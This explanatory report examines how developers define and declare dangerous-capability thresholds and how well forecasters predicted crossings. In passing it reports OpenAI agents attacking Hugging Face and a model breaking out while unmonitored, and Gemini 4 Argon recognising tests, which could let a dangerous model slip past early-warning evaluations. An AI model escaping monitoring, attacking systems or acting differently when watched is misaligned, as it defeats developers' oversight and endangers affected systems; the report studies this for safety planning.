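# Forecasting when AI models will cross their developers' dangerous-capability thresholds

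## Safety frameworks, thresholds and what counts as crossing one

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Since 2023, a growing number of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, describes the level of each one that would call for stronger protection, and specifies that protection. Each of these levels is a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI safety non-profit METR, covers twelve developers with such a policy.

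Forecasters and developers have both tried to predict when models will reach these thresholds. Their predictions are hard to check because the only dated record of a crossing is nearly always the company's announcement. A company can announce a crossing before its model has the capability, well after it does, or under a definition the company has recently rewritten.

### Three frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

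For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's policy tied thresholds to numbered sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) placed every existing Claude model under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against non-state attackers trying to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

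OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must halt further development.

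Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table below condenses the wording of version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's April 2025 text. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Non-novel: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Novel: substitutes for the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without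 human intervention. | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm at severe scale. |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold. | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting operationally relevant flaws. Critical: develops working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. |
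| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace for reasons plausibly tied to automated research. | High: equals a highly performant mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | Acceleration: AI progress runs substantially faster than its historical rate. Automation: does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. |

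Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower biological thresholds are nearly the same. Both concern a person with basic technical training. OpenAI's is crossed if that person can create a known threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the person could deploy the weapon and that it could do catastrophic damage.

The AI research thresholds are much further apart. OpenAI's High level describes a very good assistant. Anthropic's only threshold in that domain is nearer to OpenAI's Critical level, because it requires either a model that could replace Anthropic's technical staff or a visible doubling in the speed of the whole field. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings three times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to qualify,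 nor would using AI tools to keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level years before one reaches Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, so there is no declared crossing to forecast, however good Claude models get at hacking. Version 2.2 of its safety framework listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed investigation, partly because defenders can use the same skills, and version 3.4 has no row for them.

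Much of the material on forecasting uses the threshold labels from Anthropic's 2025 text. CBRN-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially advance a moderately resourced state's programme for such weapons. AI R&D-4 was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, which is how fast AI systems improve through more computing power and better algorithms combined.

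### The definitions move

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The version of 15 April 2025 reduced these to the three categories in the table. OpenAI removed persuasion on the ground that its risks did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. It split up model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a full category and moving the rest, along with nuclear and radiological risks, to a list of research topics. It also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. Dropping them complicated the scoring of a survey in which 421 forecasters had predicted OpenAI's ratings for the end of 2025.

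On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it "will evolve" the framework again. It said the change was urgent because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. No new text had appeared by early October 2026, and the April 2025 definitions still applied when OpenAI made its next declaration on 1 September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering matters such as incident reporting and the allocation of responsibility, does not replace those definitions.

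Anthropic has revised its policy more often, logging nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company now says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. As a result, crossing a threshold now triggers fewer actions that Anthropic has fixed in advance. Version 3.0 also left no threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher, so a prediction about AI R&D-4 for late 2026 no longer corresponds to any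 threshold in the policy.

Smaller revisions can also change what counts as crossing a threshold. Version 3.1, released in April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, changed how Anthropic operationalises its threshold for automated research. Version 3.4 changed this again in July, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A forecaster who wrote a careful question in March would have needed to check it against three different texts by mid-July.

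Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this version also merged the domains of AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), and was the only one released without a press release.

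### Capability, test result, declaration, precaution

People use "crossing the threshold" for any of four events: a model gains a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen; tests show that it has the ability; the company says so in public; or the company strengthens its safeguards because it cannot show that the ability is absent. These events can fall on very different dates, and some may never happen. A model may have the ability for months before anybody finds out.

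Tests tend to understate what a model can do, because models do better with good tools and prompting, which testers may not have found. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get out of a model. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic said some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

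People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, using test results as evidence. OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests that indicate a possible crossing. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results along with any other evidence. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, for example with outside experts or laboratory work. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the company's risk assessments. Neither framework defines a crossing by a number alone, and it is hard to see how a number could be enough when the definitions use words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably hardened".

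Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stronger safeguards. A declaration made on this basis is a precautionary designation, which means the developer could not rule the capability out but has not shown that the model has it. Predicting the date of a precautionary designation therefore means estimating when the developer will no longer be able to rule the capability out, which depends on the quality of its tests as much as on the model. If two companies have equally capable models, the one with cruder tests will reach that point sooner.

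A developer can also act on doubt without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but wrote in the same notice that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, which was close to what a crossing would have required.

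OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model 25 days before declaring that it had crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. OpenAI did so on 1 September, after more evaluations, writing in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". The model presumably acquired the capability before either date, but exactly when is unknown.

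### What a forecast gets scored on

A forecasting question needs an outcome that anyone can look up, so questions about threshold crossings resolve on the developer's announcement, which has a date, an author and a text. Outsiders can't look up whether a model has the capability itself, because developers often keep test results private or publish only part of them. Outsiders sometimes run their own tests, but the developer sets the threshold, and testers may disagree about what counts as meaningful help to a novice. A forecaster therefore has to predict how fast models will improve, how the developer will interpret ambiguous evidence, when it will publish, and whether the threshold will still exist by then.

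The publishing schedule alone can shift the reported date of a crossing by months. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. It must also provide an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30-day rule does not cover biological or chemical risks, so a model that Anthropic uses only internally could cross a biological threshold some time before the public hears of it.

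The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Moving a question's deadline by one day can drastically change a forecast's Brier score. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. If a forecaster had put 90% on OpenAI giving any model that designation by 31 August, the question would resolve as No and the forecast would score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 from a 50% forecast. With a deadline of 1 September, the same forecast would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, even though the forecaster understood Astra equally well in both cases. With only a handful of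 crossings to score, such accidents do not average out, so a single Brier score should not count for much.

### Why the date matters

Safeguards take a long time to build. In October 2024 Anthropic said it was preparing for ASL-3 with access checks, real-time classifiers for requests and answers, a slower layer of monitoring behind those, and a procedure for patching newly found ways around the defences. It also listed many security measures, from tighter control over the model's weights to the purchase of hardware. Much of this was still under development. Seven months later, in version 2.2 of its policy, the company still placed all its models under ASL-2. A developer that starts this work only when its tests come back positive has to delay the model's release for months or release it without protection.

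OpenAI drew the same conclusion in April 2025. It wrote that its models had until then been safe to deploy because of their limitations, and that relying on safeguards instead would take a new level of planning. Under its framework, staff should therefore start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. How well this works depends on how accurately people judge that likelihood.

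The summer of 2026 showed some of the consequences of a late start. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, and in mid-August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The incident also involved a failed forecast. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

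### The forecasts that frameworks ask for

Anthropic's first policy included a forecasting procedure based on effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The policy required Anthropic to test its models each time effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The tests were to have a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger them at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

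At ninefold yearly growth, which is Anthropic's illustrative figure and not a measurement, a sixfold increase takes a little under ten months (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If a model narrowly fails to set off the alarm, it could go on improving until the next test. The company would then have nearly seven months to get its safeguards ready if tests were three months apart, less than four if they were six months apart, and about two if it tested only at each fourfold step. Faster progress would shorten all of these. The buffer and the testing interval therefore need to be chosen together, so that the time left after a missed alarm is longer than the safeguards take to build.

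Anthropic did not fully follow this procedure in its first year. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, in one domain Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and it relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance, and extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that, in its view, capabilities were improving smoothly enough for the missing buffer to pose little risk. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. That is a reasonable position, but the developer with the most explicit duty to forecast its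 own crossings dropped its numerical buffer after finding that it could not make those forecasts with confidence.

Version 2.2 kept a simpler advance signal for AI research, a checkpoint that a model reached when it could autonomously do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks. Anthropic considered both AI R&D thresholds ruled out for a model below the checkpoint, and a model that reached it would go through the full tests. Version 3.4 has neither the fourfold rule nor the checkpoint. Anthropic now writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

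OpenAI's safety framework has always called for forecasting. The 2023 version was described as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, and the 2025 version calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" Critical. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI use forecasts to decide whether the framework covers a model still in development, but it doesn't specify a forecasting method or an interval in months or compute.

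Google DeepMind (2025) says the core of its risk assessment is early-warning evaluations, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a threshold. It also says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches specific Critical Capability Levels.

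## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests and the forecasts made of them

In March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, Phuong and colleagues at the company released *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The paper introduced a set of tests, and the researchers had professional forecasters predict when AI models would reach particular scores on them.

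Forecasting a test score is easier in some ways than forecasting a company's declaration that a model has crossed a threshold, because the forecaster doesn't have to guess how the company will read ambiguous evidence or whether it will rewrite the threshold first. But the forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps running the test, and DeepMind moved on to others. Google wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it had retired all but one of the cybersecurity tests from its earlier model cards because the rest added little information. Its verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity, AI research and misalignment rest on tests that come from, or build on, papers published after March 2024, so they can't settle whether the 2024 forecasters got the timing right. Forecasts of test scores are prone to this problem because they come due at about the time that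 models nearly master the test, when the developer has little reason to keep running it.

Google's own alerts and verdicts, published with its models since 2025, make a more usable record.

### How DeepMind sets an alert

DeepMind derives its thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, from threat modelling. Staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimum capability a model would need to do so. For cybersecurity, they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. They split each attack into seven phases, asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost the attackers, and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They want to know how much cheaper a new model would make such an attack.

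Since they can't observe that directly, they give the model hacking exercises. The "key skills" benchmark has 50 challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden, and 12 of them are hard. Each challenge isolates one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The model gets 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counts as solving it.

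That scoring rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Being generous makes sense for an early-warning test, because real attackers can also try again. However, DeepMind varies the number of attempts by model and by difficulty, so a rise in the score may partly reflect more attempts.

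An alert threshold is set below the Critical Capability Level. Google defines it so that the alert should go off when a model could reach the critical level before the next risk assessment. Like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, the gap between the two levels has to allow for both the time between tests and the time it takes to build safeguards.

To set the gap properly, DeepMind would need to know how fast scores rise and which score corresponds to the threshold. The second is much harder to determine because DeepMind defines the threshold by the additional harm expected in the world, and no number of solved exercises is equivalent to that.

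### The cybersecurity alert that stayed on

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the cybersecurity alert, in spring 2025 (Google, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, updated 9 May 2025). Every later model in the table down to Gemini 3.1 Pro also set it off, and each time Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

| Model | Domain | Google's judgement |
|---|---|---|
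| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Cybersecurity | Above the alert, below the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cybersecurity | Above the alert, below the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Above the alert; at first Google could not rule out the threshold, then judged the model below it |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cybersecurity | Above the alert, below the threshold |
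| Gemini 3 Pro | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Below the alert under a revised framework |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Manipulation; AI research | Below the alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cybersecurity | Above the alert, below the threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Cybersecurity; biological | "Cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the threshold |

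Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, but the alert status stayed the same. On two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut. Google's specialists read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have succeeded in the intended way, and counted both.

Only one hard challenge was left, so the benchmark could hardly measure further improvement. DeepMind had expected this and worked with an outside partner on harder challenges. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the model must find the target, exploit a weakness, map the network and exploit another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from beginning to end. Google relied on this result, which it called preliminary, to confirm that the model was below the threshold.

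There is a good argument for treating the two sets of challenges differently, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Solving the steps separately is therefore weak evidence that a model can automate a whole operation.

One objection to early-warning tests is that a developer can respond to any alarm by writing a harder test. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed for this. If a model reached an alert before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. Adding tests is much less disruptive than pausing. In this case, DeepMind started on the harder challenges because it expected the old ones to become inadequate, which makes them look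 less like an excuse. Still, a score of 0 out of 13 doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding, since it could have failed at the first step every time or at the last.

Cyber skills improved again with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026 according to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026). In the model card passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that annotates company documents, Google again concluded that the model was above the alert but did not provide enough uplift to reach the threshold.

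After an alert first goes off, it gives a forecaster no new information. Someone who took the first alert as a sign that a declaration was one or two models away, and put 80% on Google declaring a cybersecurity crossing by the end of February 2026, would have received a Brier score of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, because Google declared none by then. A company that wants time to prepare should still set its alert early and accept a long wait, because a missed alert does far more harm than a premature one. But the earlier the alert, the less it helps a forecaster estimate the date of the crossing. That estimate requires the test scores themselves, preferably from a test that models can partly complete but are not close to finishing.

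### The biological alert that went away

In biology, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that Deep Think was the first Gemini model to set off the alert for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the threshold itself. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. Until then, the early-warning test had given no advance warning of a possible crossing, because the same model prompted both the alert and the doubt about the threshold.

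Under its framework, DeepMind adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and threat models. If the evidence still does not rule out that a model has reached a threshold, DeepMind designates it, as a precaution, as one that it "cannot rule out being at" the threshold and applies safeguards accordingly. In Deep Think's case, this uncertainty was temporary.

Three months later Gemini 3 Pro fell below the alert threshold, though it was not obviously weaker than Deep Think in biology. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, Google found statistically significant improvements, including a notable one over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. It found no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The framework, however, had changed in September 2025, when Google DeepMind sharpened its threshold definitions and described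 a more holistic assessment built around its early-warning tests. Google wrote that the new method looked more directly at additional harm in the real world, while the old one had focused mainly on capability in isolation. This revised standard is the most likely reason that the alert was dropped.

Google's evidence for its verdict included the model's answers to open-ended questions, which were mostly accurate but added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model mainly saved time. Outside testers found that it gave some help to technically trained users, but gave minimal help to people with less training and sometimes set them back. Knowledge tests alone would not have shown these limits, because a model needs more than correct answers to help someone build a weapon.

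The verdict was based on expected harm, which depends on the model, who the attackers are, and what else they can find. A forecaster can extrapolate from test scores, but the extrapolation fails when the company changes what the scores are measured against. Google kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro anyway, as a precaution.

The remaining verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro were less close. DeepMind tested its AI research ability on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering problems that take people several hours. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold. In a manipulation study with 610 participants, it changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than printed arguments did on most measures, though not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It solved 3 of 11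 challenges on situational awareness (working out and using facts about its own deployment) and 1 of 4 on stealth.

### Gemini 4 Argon: approaching or reached?

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The verdicts are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October.

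In the report's summary, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the thresholds for cybersecurity and for biological information. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. Read literally, the summary falls short of declaring a crossing, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. Google's wording for a precautionary designation was that it could not rule out a model "being at" the threshold. thezvi took the finding to mean that Argon's capabilities were potentially crossing key thresholds. A forecasting question that asked whether Google would declare a crossing in 2026 could end in a dispute over the summary's wording.

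Google acted more like a company whose model had crossed the threshold. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google released Argon first to selected cyber defenders and said that releasing capabilities at this level safely required a phased approach. Google was still strengthening safeguards against cyber, biological and related misuse before the broad release.

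The summary also listed a Tracked Capability Level, for stealth and situational awareness, among the levels Argon might be approaching. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says these newer levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. They give DeepMind a formal step between no concern and declaring a crossing. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although it was automating some parts with people still involved.

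If Argon counts as the crossing, the cybersecurity alert gave about 17 months' notice, from May 2025 to October 2026. If it doesn't, the cybersecurity threshold has not yet been crossed. In biology, the first alert came 14 months before the crossing, but in between Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the alert level. Whether or not Argon counts, Google still had to restrict the release while it finished its safeguards, despite the long notice.

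thezvi objects to the way developers now reach such verdicts. They run many tests and then decide how the whole picture looks, which works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He considers the decisions of the three leading developers reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. He also found many scores in the Argon report impossible to interpret.

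Argon was also much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it was being tested. thezvi found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an early-warning test could fail to trigger an alert for a model that is already dangerous, and a longer gap between alert and threshold would not reliably fix that.

Google introduced its next model within a month, on 28 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can tell which software flaws are exploitable, and that Google again limited access to a group of cyber defenders at first. The article does not report whether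 the model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. With models four weeks apart, an alert one model before a crossing could leave Google only a month to prepare.

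## The survey of 421 forecasters on OpenAI's 2025 risk levels

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran a public survey on how AI would progress in the coming year. Five questions were about benchmark scores, one was about AI companies' revenue, one was about public opinion, and four were about whether OpenAI would report a higher level of risk from its models by the end of 2025. Unlike the forecasters who worked with Google DeepMind in 2024, who predicted only test scores, AI Digest's respondents also had to predict what a company would announce.

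### Who answered and what they predicted

The survey had 421 respondents after the organisers filtered the data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Some well-known forecasters also took part. Every question was optional, and 345 people answered the one on Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

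Half of the forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If a group with these views misjudges when dangerous capabilities will arrive, it will probably predict them too early.

The four risk questions used OpenAI's 2023 framework, which rates models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Their starting point was o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and they covered "pre-mitigation" ratings, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of the median forecast.

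| Risk area | o1-preview's rating | Rating needed for a Yes | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void | none |

The starting ratings are from Epoch AI. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, their May 2025 progress report, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) list o1-preview as Low for weapons and Medium for cybersecurity. That looks like a slip, because they also say the questions were about exceeding o1-preview's ratings, and the cybersecurity question was about reaching Medium.

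A Medium rating had no practical consequences at OpenAI, whereas a High rating meant that the company should add safeguards before releasing the model. So only the weapons and persuasion questions were about thresholds that matter for safety planning, and the persuasion question became void when OpenAI removed the category. That left the weapons question as the survey's only scored forecast of such a threshold crossing. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would declare the crossing, which it later did.

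### A score of 0.26

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. Without the weapons question, the average falls to a respectable 0.14 or so.

Neither number is good evidence of skill or the lack of it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly when the probabilities are close to 50%. If 60% was the right probability for the cybersecurity question, the expected score would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.21 for the weapons question and 0.23 for model autonomy, for an average of about 0.23. The median forecast scored only 0.03 worse, and a gap that small on three questions could easily be luck.

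The way the questions became void also skews the score in favour of forecasters who expected Yes. Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on cybersecurity, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was the first on model autonomy. The organisers could count each question as Yes straight away. OpenAI then rewrote its framework in mid-April 2025 and removed the Medium rating. If no model had reached Medium on either by then, the organisers would probably have had to void both questions rather than score them as No. All three scored outcomes were Yes, so a reckless forecaster who put 99% on every question would have beaten everyone who thought carefully about it.

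The score also does not show whether respondents expected these ratings so soon. Both came by 15 April, within 85 days of the survey's close. If the chance of a crossing had been constant throughout the year, a 60% chance by 31 December would have implied only about a 20% chance by 15 April, and a 65% chance about 23%. A question with a single deadline gives a forecast the same score whether the crossing comes in February or December, but the difference matters greatly to a company that has to build safeguards.

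### How the weapons question became a Yes

In May 2025 the organisers said they would resolve the weapons question as ambiguous. The April rewrite had narrowed the category to biological and chemical risks, so OpenAI would no longer issue the rating the question was about. Binksmith and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had found that its latest models, o3 and o4-mini, were below the new High threshold.

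The organisers resolved the question as Yes after all when they scored the survey. Epoch AI's explanation is that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, "seems to have met this bar", and it refers readers to the survey's page for the reasoning behind the resolutions. The bar was the 2023 definition of High. A model could meet it by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, or by giving enough help that anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university biology course, could create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

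There is a good case for this ruling, since renaming a category is a poor reason to throw out a forecast. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for High, which concerns novices creating known biological or chemical threats, is very close to the 2023 wording about people with basic training. A model that reaches the new threshold would almost certainly have reached the old one. OpenAI had treated a model as High in this area since July 2025, as a precaution.

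However, the question was about whether OpenAI would *report* a rating of High on a particular scale, which the company had abolished. A strict judge could have kept the question void, or even resolved it as No. The average Brier score was 0.26, but it would have been 0.14 if the question had stayed void and 0.12 if it had resolved as No. Whether these forecasters beat a coin toss therefore depends on one ruling about a rewritten document. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's Eli Lifland was in charge of the resolutions and the scoring method, and he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

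OpenAI's July declaration was a precautionary designation, so the Yes outcome shows only that respondents underestimated the chance of an announcement. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much language models could help non-experts with biological weapons. They may have, but a respondent could also have forecast 30% because they expected the models to remain of little help and forgot that OpenAI might act simply because it was uncertain about the risk.

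### Why respondents put the weapons question so low

Many of the respondents who gave reasons argued that models would struggle to come up with truly novel threats, and as far as Epoch AI knows, they were right. However, a model could also reach High by helping people with basic training. Respondents didn't expect models to do that either.

They also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher rating. Epoch AI gives this explanation only a small role because the same reluctance should have lowered the forecasts in every risk area. But OpenAI had little to lose by reporting a Medium, whereas a High meant extra work before release and unwelcome attention. A respondent who expected under-reporting should therefore have lowered their forecasts much more on the two questions about High than on the two about Medium. The medians fit this pattern, at 30% and 40% for High and 60% and 65%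 for Medium. They fit equally well if respondents simply thought High was harder to reach, so we can't tell from them how much the suspicion of OpenAI mattered.

Early in 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for Deep Research that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future. This was the best evidence available about the date of the crossing, but the survey had already closed. Remarks like this are probably a better guide to when a developer will declare a crossing than theories about corporate incentives, since a developer that fears being blamed for a disaster also has a reason to declare early.

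### The benchmark forecasts were much closer

The same people did well on most of the benchmark questions, as the results in the table show.

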